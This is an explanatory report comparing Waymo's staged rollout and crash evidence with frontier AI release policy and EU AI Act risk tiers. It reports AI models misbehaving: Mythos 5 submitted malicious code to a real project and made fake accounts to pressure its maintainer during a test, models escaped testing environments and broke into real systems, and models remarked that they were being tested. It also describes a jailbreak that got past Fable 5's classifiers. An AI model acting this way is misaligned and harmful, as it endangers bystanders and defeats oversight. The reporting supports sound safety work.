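In September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The figures cover 271 million driverless miles, and the reductions are larger for pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). Waymo also reported 95% fewer serious crashes (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

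The 841 figure is an estimate of how many more injury crashes human drivers would have had than Waymo's cars over the same distance. Waymo takes crash rates for human drivers in the areas where it operates, adjusts them, and multiplies them by its own mileage. Its figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and about 185 for Waymo's cars.

The result depends on the human crash rate, which is uncertain because people don't report every crash. Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that official figures miss about 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. Waymo has to report its own crashes to the federal government, so comparing them with unadjusted police records would make its cars look worse than they are, and adjusting the records too much would make them look better. But even if the true number for human drivers were a quarter lower, at about 770, Waymo's cars would still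 have had 76% fewer injury crashes.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, found a smaller but still large difference over about 50 million miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical, noting that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. Even so, two analyses by different authors, covering different mileages, both favour Waymo by a wide margin.

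The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that had stopped for a pedestrian, and another car then struck him. Neither crash suggests that the Waymo drove badly.

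Waymo's 271 million miles is almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. With no deaths, that mileage would have put the upper bound on Waymo's death rate at about 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the human average. With two deaths, the upper bound is about 2.3, so the mileage alone cannot show that the cars are less deadly than human drivers. Leaving out crashes that other drivers caused would lower Waymo's count, but a fair comparison would have to do the same for human drivers. The national average also includes rural highways and motorcycles, while Waymo's taxis drive mainly in cities. The large fall in serious crashes is a better reason than the death count to expect fewer deaths.

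### The reversals of 2026

On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways. The company accepted restrictions and made changes, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars over the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Such recalls are usually software updates, so the cars need not go to a garage. Waymo later resumed freeway rides.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports. In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past Highway Patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety".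 The order covers Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

Waymo told Paoletto that the construction-site incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, but it also took its cars off freeways in every other market, where the order did not apply. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company had already halted freeway rides in California once that year. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that Waymo issued two more recalls within days, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over places where people direct traffic by hand.

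The rollback was quick and well targeted. The DMV acted six days after the cars entered the closure, and the taxis kept running on ordinary streets, where they have their best record. The decision to return to freeways after the May incidents looks much worse. Waymo may have had too little evidence that its changes worked, or evidence from closures unlike the one on Route 101. If its cars had passed 1,000 closures (an invented number) without an error after the fix, their failure rate could still have been as high as one in 333, by the rule of three. At that rate, a fleet that met 100 closures a day would have entered one every three or four days.

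There is similar doubt about Waymo's fix for school buses. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had slowed or stopped for a bus could then drive past it. On 6 November 2026 the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a query into whether the fix had worked. The query covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated them all, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

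*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo says it has received no citations involving school buses since March. Both accounts can be true if most of the later incidents took place between November 2025 and March 2026, and a further change may then have solved the problem. But the months without a citation include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone notices or films it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the query is not a finding against Waymo and that the total number of incidents is not public.

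California treated Waymo's former rival Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, far more severely than Waymo, which lost access to one kind of road. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits. It considered the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting their safety, saying that Cruise had not initially shown it footage of the dragging. Cruise then halted driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. The woman's serious injuries explain part of the difference in treatment. The DMV's distrust of Cruise also explains part of it, because a regulator that relies on a company's own data can restrict a single activity only if it believes what the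 company says about the others.

### How a good average can hide a recurring fault

Waymo's cars can have a low rate of injury crashes despite their repeated failures because rare faults have little effect on injury statistics. Suppose a fleet enters a closed work zone once every 10 million miles, and one entry in 50 injures a worker (both figures are invented). Over 271 million miles, the cars would enter about 27 work zones and injure about 0.5 workers on average. Adding that to 185 injury crashes would barely change the total. The cars could be much worse than human drivers at this one task and still have 82% fewer injury crashes overall.

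Crash figures also leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. A car that passes a stopped school bus appears in them only if it hits someone. To judge this behaviour, Waymo and NHTSA need to know how many stopped buses the cars met as well as how many they passed. Austin's 19 violations would mean a failure rate of about 1 in 105 if the cars met 2,000 stopped buses, but about 1 in 10,500 if they met 200,000. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, so comparing the cars with them requires the human rate too.

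Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, as three of them did on Route 101. Human errors are usually less connected, so we learn little about the next driver from one who misreads a row of cones. In the crash total, the software mistakes count as separate events, though they may come from one fault that will recur at every similar closure until someone fixes it.

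In principle, Waymo's method accounts for these problems. Waymo warned in a 2023 paper that overall rates can hide poor performance in particular situations, and its 2025 criteria include violations per encounter and situations that could cause serious injury. The targets may have been too loose, or the tests of the fixes may not have resembled the closures and buses the cars encountered next. A fix can work on every recorded incident and still fail when a crew arranges its cones differently. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the targets and results.

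### What delay costs

Delaying the release of a safer car also leads to deaths, because people who cannot take it usually take a more dangerous one. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this argument for RAND in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in most of their scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over several decades.

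Waymo's record strengthens their argument, since its reported reduction in injury crashes already exceeds their 75% threshold. At the reported rate, its cars prevent about three injury crashes for every million miles they drive in place of human drivers. If regulators had demanded 275 million miles without a death before allowing passengers, Waymo might never have carried any, and most of the 841 crashes it claims to have prevented might have happened. The true benefit is probably smaller, since taxis also drive empty between rides and some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. Regulators in 2020 could not know how safe the cars would be. A staged rollout let them find out while the fleet was small, and it would have limited the harm if the cars had been less safe.

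The argument gives much less support to keeping the cars on freeways in November 2026. Waymo's overall record comes largely from slower streets, so it is weak evidence about freeways and weaker still about roadworks. A freeway pause would also do less harm than stopping the service. Suppose the pause removes 2 million freeway miles a week (an invented figure). If human drivers took over all those miles, and Waymo's overall advantage applied to freeways, the pause would lead to about six extra injury crashes a week. In practice, many passengers would still take a Waymo by a slower route.

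Faster expansion mainly benefits passengers and other road users, while road crews and schoolchildren bear much of the risk from these two faults. Even if the national injury rate falls, workers can remain at risk behind cones that the cars do not reliably recognise.

The DMV could protect those workers without requiring hundreds of millions of miles of driving, because lane closures are far more common than deaths. If the cars met about 3,000 closures without entering one, that would show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Test cars with safety drivers would take 60 days to reach that number if they met 50 closures a day. The DMV would have to require a varied set of closures, including some it had not shown Waymo in advance, and a new count if Waymo changed the relevant software.

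## Restricted and delayed release of frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, cannot use everyday failures to learn about the harms they fear most, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Waymo and its regulator can count and learn from the errors its cars make at closed lanes, because the cars meet closed lanes every day and most of those errors hurt nobody.

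The absence of catastrophic attacks carried out with a model's help is very weak evidence of safety. If the chance of one were, for illustration, 1% a year, the world would have an even chance of going 69 years without one. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, ten years without an attack would show with 95% confidence only that the chance was below about 26% a year.

Attackers also look for failures on purpose. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries and a 95% chance in 300. An attacker needs only one success, so pass@k is the right measure of the danger. If the developer closes an account after five blocked requests, 300 tries take 60 accounts, which is one reason to monitor accounts as well as filter requests. Real attempts are not independent, though, because a trick that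 works once usually works again, and its inventor can share it.

Releasing a model to a random 1% of users does little to prevent misuse, because a determined attacker can open accounts until one is included. Developers of frontier models therefore tend to choose first users they trust. These users seldom attempt anything dangerous, so the developer learns little from them about misuse and has to recruit people to attack the model.

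### Capability thresholds

Developers can't wait for incidents, so they test what harm a model could help someone do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised stricter safeguards. Anthropic published a policy based on such thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done the same by mid-2024. Some safeguards limit what users can get from the model. Others protect its weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the whole model.

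Developers can apply the safeguards before they are sure that a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. This seems right when a missed danger could kill thousands of people and an unnecessary filter would mostly annoy them.

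Written tests are an imperfect measure of how much a model helps in practice. Models now beat experts on written questions about laboratory work, but a person who has read the right answer may still ruin the experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others (four or five people in each group). The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance.

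The trial was unusually careful, with a statistical plan registered before anyone knew who had been in which group. But a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if completion rises from about 7% to about 22%, so it would probably have missed a doubling. The participants were also novices, so the result doesn't show how much a model would help a trained biologist.

The trial is also evidence about old models. The laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. Anthropic released three successive versions of its leading model between June and November 2026, so the results of a trial of the first version on the same schedule would have appeared after the third was on sale.

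In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached Anthropic's higher biology threshold, for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, for help with weapons that are not novel. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the judgement about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

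Anthropic's results give his doubt some support. On a simulated robotics test, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a score of 27.6% for one version of its general-use model and 64.9% for the next, released ten weeks later. Over the same period, the restricted version's score on a protein-design test rose only from 79.1% to 85.1%. If biology scores had jumped as the robotics score did, Anthropic might not have found out until it tested the new model. It could still have stopped the release at that point, but the weights would already have existed and someone could have stolen them.

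### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued a piece of text, often convincingly. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It held back the largest, with 1.5 billion, because it worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

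Between the stages, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how believable the generated text was and how well software could detect it. Two recent computer science graduates built their own version of the largest model and published it in August, so OpenAI's delay in releasing that model restricted access less than intended.

Waiting for evidence of misuse was reasonable for GPT-2, because a wave of machine-written spam would probably have been noticeable and would not have been catastrophic. Waiting would be reckless for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI also could not reverse any of these releases, because people had downloaded the weights. With GPT-3, in 2020, it kept the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests to the model, so it could roll back a release.

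### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic chose a narrower first stage in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Defenders can use this skill to repair flaws, but attackers can use it to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company wanted to give defenders a head start. Eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received access first, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gave priority to companies the internet depends on and to maintainers of open-source software, according to its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

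A head start helps only if defenders use it to repair their software before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. Repairs also have to reach users quickly. In one test, Mythos wrote a working attack on an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

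In June Anthropic split the product in two, using the same underlying model with different levels of safeguards (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Everyone could use Fable 5, which passed requests on some risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers access to Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards. It has kept this division in the two later versions.

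| Date in 2026 | Version | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations, later about 150 more |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Everyone |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | A small group of vetted defenders and infrastructure providers |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody, after a US government order |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Over 100 US companies and federal agencies |
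| 1 July | Fable 5 | Everyone |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Everyone |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Everyone |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Organisations approved for work in cybersecurity or life sciences |

The source for the September stage is Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and the source for the November stage is Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

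Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. The threshold formula for sepsis alerts supports this choice. If a missed dangerous request did a million times as much harm as a needless block, the classifier should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, even though nearly all the requests it blocked would be harmless. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Software, unlike nurses, doesn't start to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong, so the limit is how many needless blocks customers will tolerate.

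### The suspension of June 2026

Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality at login. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could use a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The jailbreak led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

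Anthropic considered this a minor failure because older and weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong. The company had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, but outsiders with access to the other models could check its comparison.

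Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the models returned in the order they were first released, with the selected users of Mythos regaining access before the general public. The suspension showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide almost immediately. It also took Mythos away from the defenders who were using it to repair software, so withdrawing a model as a precaution can itself increase risk.

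A shared severity scale might have led to a milder response. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon method would presumably score low on the first measure. Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It has also agreed to let government testers examine important new models and their safeguards before broad release.

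### Vetting thousands of users

OpenAI has offered vetted access more widely through Trusted Access for Cyber, which it began in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can apply for whole teams. Approved users can do security work that the ordinary safeguards might block. In April OpenAI added a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and said it would extend the scheme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

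A wider access scheme helps people whom a short list of large companies would leave out, such as a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software. It is also more likely to admit someone who would misuse the model or let a thief take over their account. If one approved user in 2,000 were such a person (an invented figure), a scheme with 200 users would have about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a scheme with 5,000 users about a 92% chance. Counting organisations instead of people understates this risk, because one approved bank may have hundreds of employees using the model.

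Anthropic has moved closer to OpenAI's approach by letting security teams and life scientists apply for access. By default, it keeps data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. The monitoring can reveal misuse that vetting failed to prevent, though possibly only after the model has helped the user.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer suspend access or monitor use. Anyone who downloads the file can run the model on their own computers, and the developer can't find or delete the copies. The classifiers run on the developer's servers, so users of a downloaded copy can avoid them. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

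A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to test the most dangerous version that someone else could make from them. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it fine-tuned a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this copy did not reach its high-risk level.

There is still a strong case for open release. Researchers can study an open model's internals, a hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and small firms can adapt one cheaply. Nobody can switch it off, either. In June, customers worldwide lost access to Fable 5 because of one government's order, a risk that people who had built their work on an open model did not face.

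Supporters also argue that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, the extra harm it makes possible beyond what people could do with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues make this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Anthropic made a similar argument in June when it pointed out that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Kimi K2.7 comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company that usually publishes its models' weights.

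Marginal risk is a good argument for publishing a model that resembles those already available, but not for publishing the first model to reach a dangerous level of ability. It can also mislead if each release counts as harmless because it is only slightly better than the last. Restricted release gives only temporary protection, because other developers catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Defenders can repair a great deal of software in that time. The same delay gives less protection against a new pathogen, because a vaccine would have to be designed, tested, made and given to people.

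### The delays of November 2026

In late November Amodei announced three further restrictions, each on a different stage of a model's development or use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies need to slow down enough to develop AI safely. He opposes stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The earliest of these restrictions comes before the model exists. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay.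 A stolen model is as hard to recall as a published one, so it makes sense to improve security before training the model.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." The company had separately limited its staff's use of one model while it did more testing and strengthened its monitoring. Fable 5.2 was released generally three weeks before the announcement, so the pause affects its successors.

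The last restriction is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The fear is that models will improve their successors faster than people can check the results. A hidden fault could then spread from one model to the next before any customer has used either. Amodei suggests that a law should require 60 to 90 days at first, so Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of his proposed minimum. Two weeks is long enough to find some faults, since the government acted on the Fable 5 jailbreak three days after launch, but it may be too short to reveal misbehavior that is rare or occurs only in long projects.

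Eli Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, estimated how much difference these delays will make. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the six weeks, so Anthropic can presumably start in January with better methods and make up most of the lost time. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, from a model with many debatable assumptions.

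Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing what Anthropic gives up by delaying, while Lifland's three days is an estimate of how much later dangerous AI arrives. Neither figure measures the security benefit that Anthropic gave as its reason for the delay. If the extra work prevents the theft of the weights, it will be worth far more than three days, but even a longer delay would achieve little if security is no better in January.

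Outsiders can't easily tell which of these is happening. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a pretence. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January, but he has not published a standard for security or alignment. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to its employees', and they could give outsiders a way to check if they are free to publish what they find.

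Lifland would go much further. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risk very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. The disagreement matters for release policy because a pause of weeks is useful only if the remaining problems can be solved in roughly that time.

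### Safety cases for frontier models

To end a pause, a company needs a way to show that it has done enough, and many researchers propose a safety case like the one Waymo uses. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make: that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even if it could cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

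The argument from weakness is the easiest to test, and developers relied on it for years. If a model fails at every step of an attack, even when experts help it, they don't need to prove much about its filters. Anthropic can no longer use this argument for Mythos 5 in cybersecurity, because it considers the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. A case for Fable 5 would have to depend on controls, and might look like this (Anthropic has not published it in this form):

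| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fable 5 gives attackers no dangerous ability that they could not get from other available models |
| Argument | Classifiers block dangerous requests, and monitoring catches repeated attempts |
| Evidence | By the end of June, testers had found no jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of harmful behaviour |
| Limitations | Attackers will try methods that the testers did not |
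| What would reopen the case | A jailbreak that works for many kinds of attack, or a more capable model behind the same classifiers |

The evidence is the weakest part, because a search that finds nothing may have been a poor one. Feakins and colleagues made the same complaint about safety cases for advanced AI in general. A stronger case would report how many hours skilled people had spent attacking the model, whether they could find deliberately planted faults, and how quickly the company had fixed earlier faults. The last row would also explain the November pause, since a classifier good enough for one model may be too weak for its successor.

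Companies have begun to publish documents of this kind, but few of them qualify. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 models would sabotage people's work, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the report and broadly agreed with its conclusion, though not with every argument. Most developers had offered less, but Anthropic still chose the question, the evidence and the level of risk it would accept.

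Amodei wants governments to be able to block the training or release of models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. He prefers this to limiting the computing power companies may spend on AI research, because under his scheme a company could move faster by making its models safer. Lifland prefers the limit on computing power, though he still thinks the government should have the power to block a model. He expects bitter disputes over whether a model is safe enough, because risk assessment is so immature. Inspectors can measure computing power much more easily than they can judge a company's argument that its model is safe. Amodei's scheme has better incentives if someone can judge those arguments reliably, but until then a crude but measurable limit may be harder to evade.

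### When a test causes the harm

To find out what an attacker could do with a model, testers often switch off its safeguards and give it realistic tools, which can put other people at risk. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was assessing Mythos 5's cybersecurity abilities with its cyber safeguards off and internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

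CyberScoop reports other failures of this kind over the summer, when models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies got out of internal testing environments and some broke into real systems while pursuing an objective.

Pre-launch tests had given little warning. Anthropic had rated misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. That assessment was automated, and an average over many artificial situations can easily miss what a model does in a long, realistic task. When the institute replayed the July scenario, the model attacked just as often after being told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside a test.

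Testers can protect bystanders by cutting the model's connection to the internet and giving it a copy of the systems it needs, but a copy is less realistic. They can reduce this conflict between safety and realism by running the test itself as a staged rollout. They can start in a sealed copy, have a person approve anything that would leave it, and allow live access only for what they cannot test in the copy.

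They also need to test the containment, using harmless targets. If a model escapes in one run in 1,000, the chance of at least one escape in 5,000 runs is 99%. The maintainer in July had not agreed to take part in a test.

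## Risk classes in law: the European Union, Canada and the United States

Companies such as Anthropic set their own capability thresholds, which determine how they test their models. For some everyday uses of AI, governments have started to decide what testing is required. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies and public bodies, while Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and a 2025 memo from the White House budget office apply only to federal agencies. All three sort uses of AI into risk classes, which determine the tests and controls a system needs.

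### The European Union's tiers

According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the law sorts AI uses into four tiers. The first consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The second covers high-risk uses, which can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, such as scoring exams or sorting job applications. The third covers uses subject to transparency rules, such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are talking to a machine. The fourth covers all other uses, which the Act does not regulate.

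EU law classes an AI use as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. The second is when the use is on a list covering eight areas, such as education, employment, public benefits and policing. The list is exhaustive, so the high-risk duties don't apply to a dangerous use that is missing from it until the Commission adds it.

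A provider (the organisation that develops a system or puts its name on it) can exempt a listed use if the software does only minor work, such as sorting documents or polishing a report that a person has finished. It can't claim the exemption if the system profiles people. Adding a human reviewer is not enough on its own to qualify, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The international guidance on medical software also rates the risk before taking safeguards into account.

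### What a high-risk provider must do

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to manage risk for as long as the system is in use. The provider must list the foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. For a fraud screener, one threshold might be wrongly flagging fewer than 5% of honest applicants.

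This amounts to a gate, but the Act doesn't specify how strict it should be, so one provider could choose 5% and another 25%. Technical standards were supposed to help, and a provider that follows an officially published one is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only the standard on quality management.

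Providers can also run real-world trials before release. Article 60 requires a plan approved by the authorities and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. A city can cancel a wrong flag on a welfare application, but the applicant may already have waited weeks for money.

A trial can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Amsterdam's pilot handled about 320 applications a month, so a full year would have supplied about 3,800. But under the assumptions used earlier, the city would have needed about 5,400 to reliably detect a moderate gap between men and women. The time limit protects participants, but a small city might have to run a trial jointly with others to learn whether its model is fair.

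The provider must design the system so that people can understand its output, override it, stop it and stay aware that they may tend to trust it too much. After release, the provider must collect performance data and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outside body examines the system before release.

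### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties have not taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July, days before the first were due to apply.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on the first eight practices | In force since February 2025 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
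| Duties on general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Openness about chatbots and AI-generated content | In force since August 2026, but older generators had until 2 December to mark their output |
| High-risk duties for listed uses | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

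The legislators gave two main reasons for the delay: the standards were late, and many countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones the problem. The delay still seems reasonable, because without a standard, a provider setting a threshold is largely guessing what an inspector will accept. But the new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready.

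Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies sold later, provided they are the same type and model. A company that sells its first CV-sorting program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the requirements. This gives companies a reason to leave old designs unchanged. Epic's second sepsis model was much better than its first, but under a rule like this one, the improvement could have triggered duties that the first version avoided. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they never change.

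### Separate duties for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and providers' duties depend on what their models can do rather than how people use them. Every provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

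A model's developer can therefore have legal duties before the high-risk rules apply to a customer who builds a high-risk product on the model. If a recruitment firm had used a frontier model to rank job applicants in December 2026, the developer would have had to test the model for catastrophic misuse, but the high-risk rules would not yet have required anyone to test whether the rankings were accurate or fair. Ordinary discrimination and data protection law would still have applied.

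### Canada's four levels

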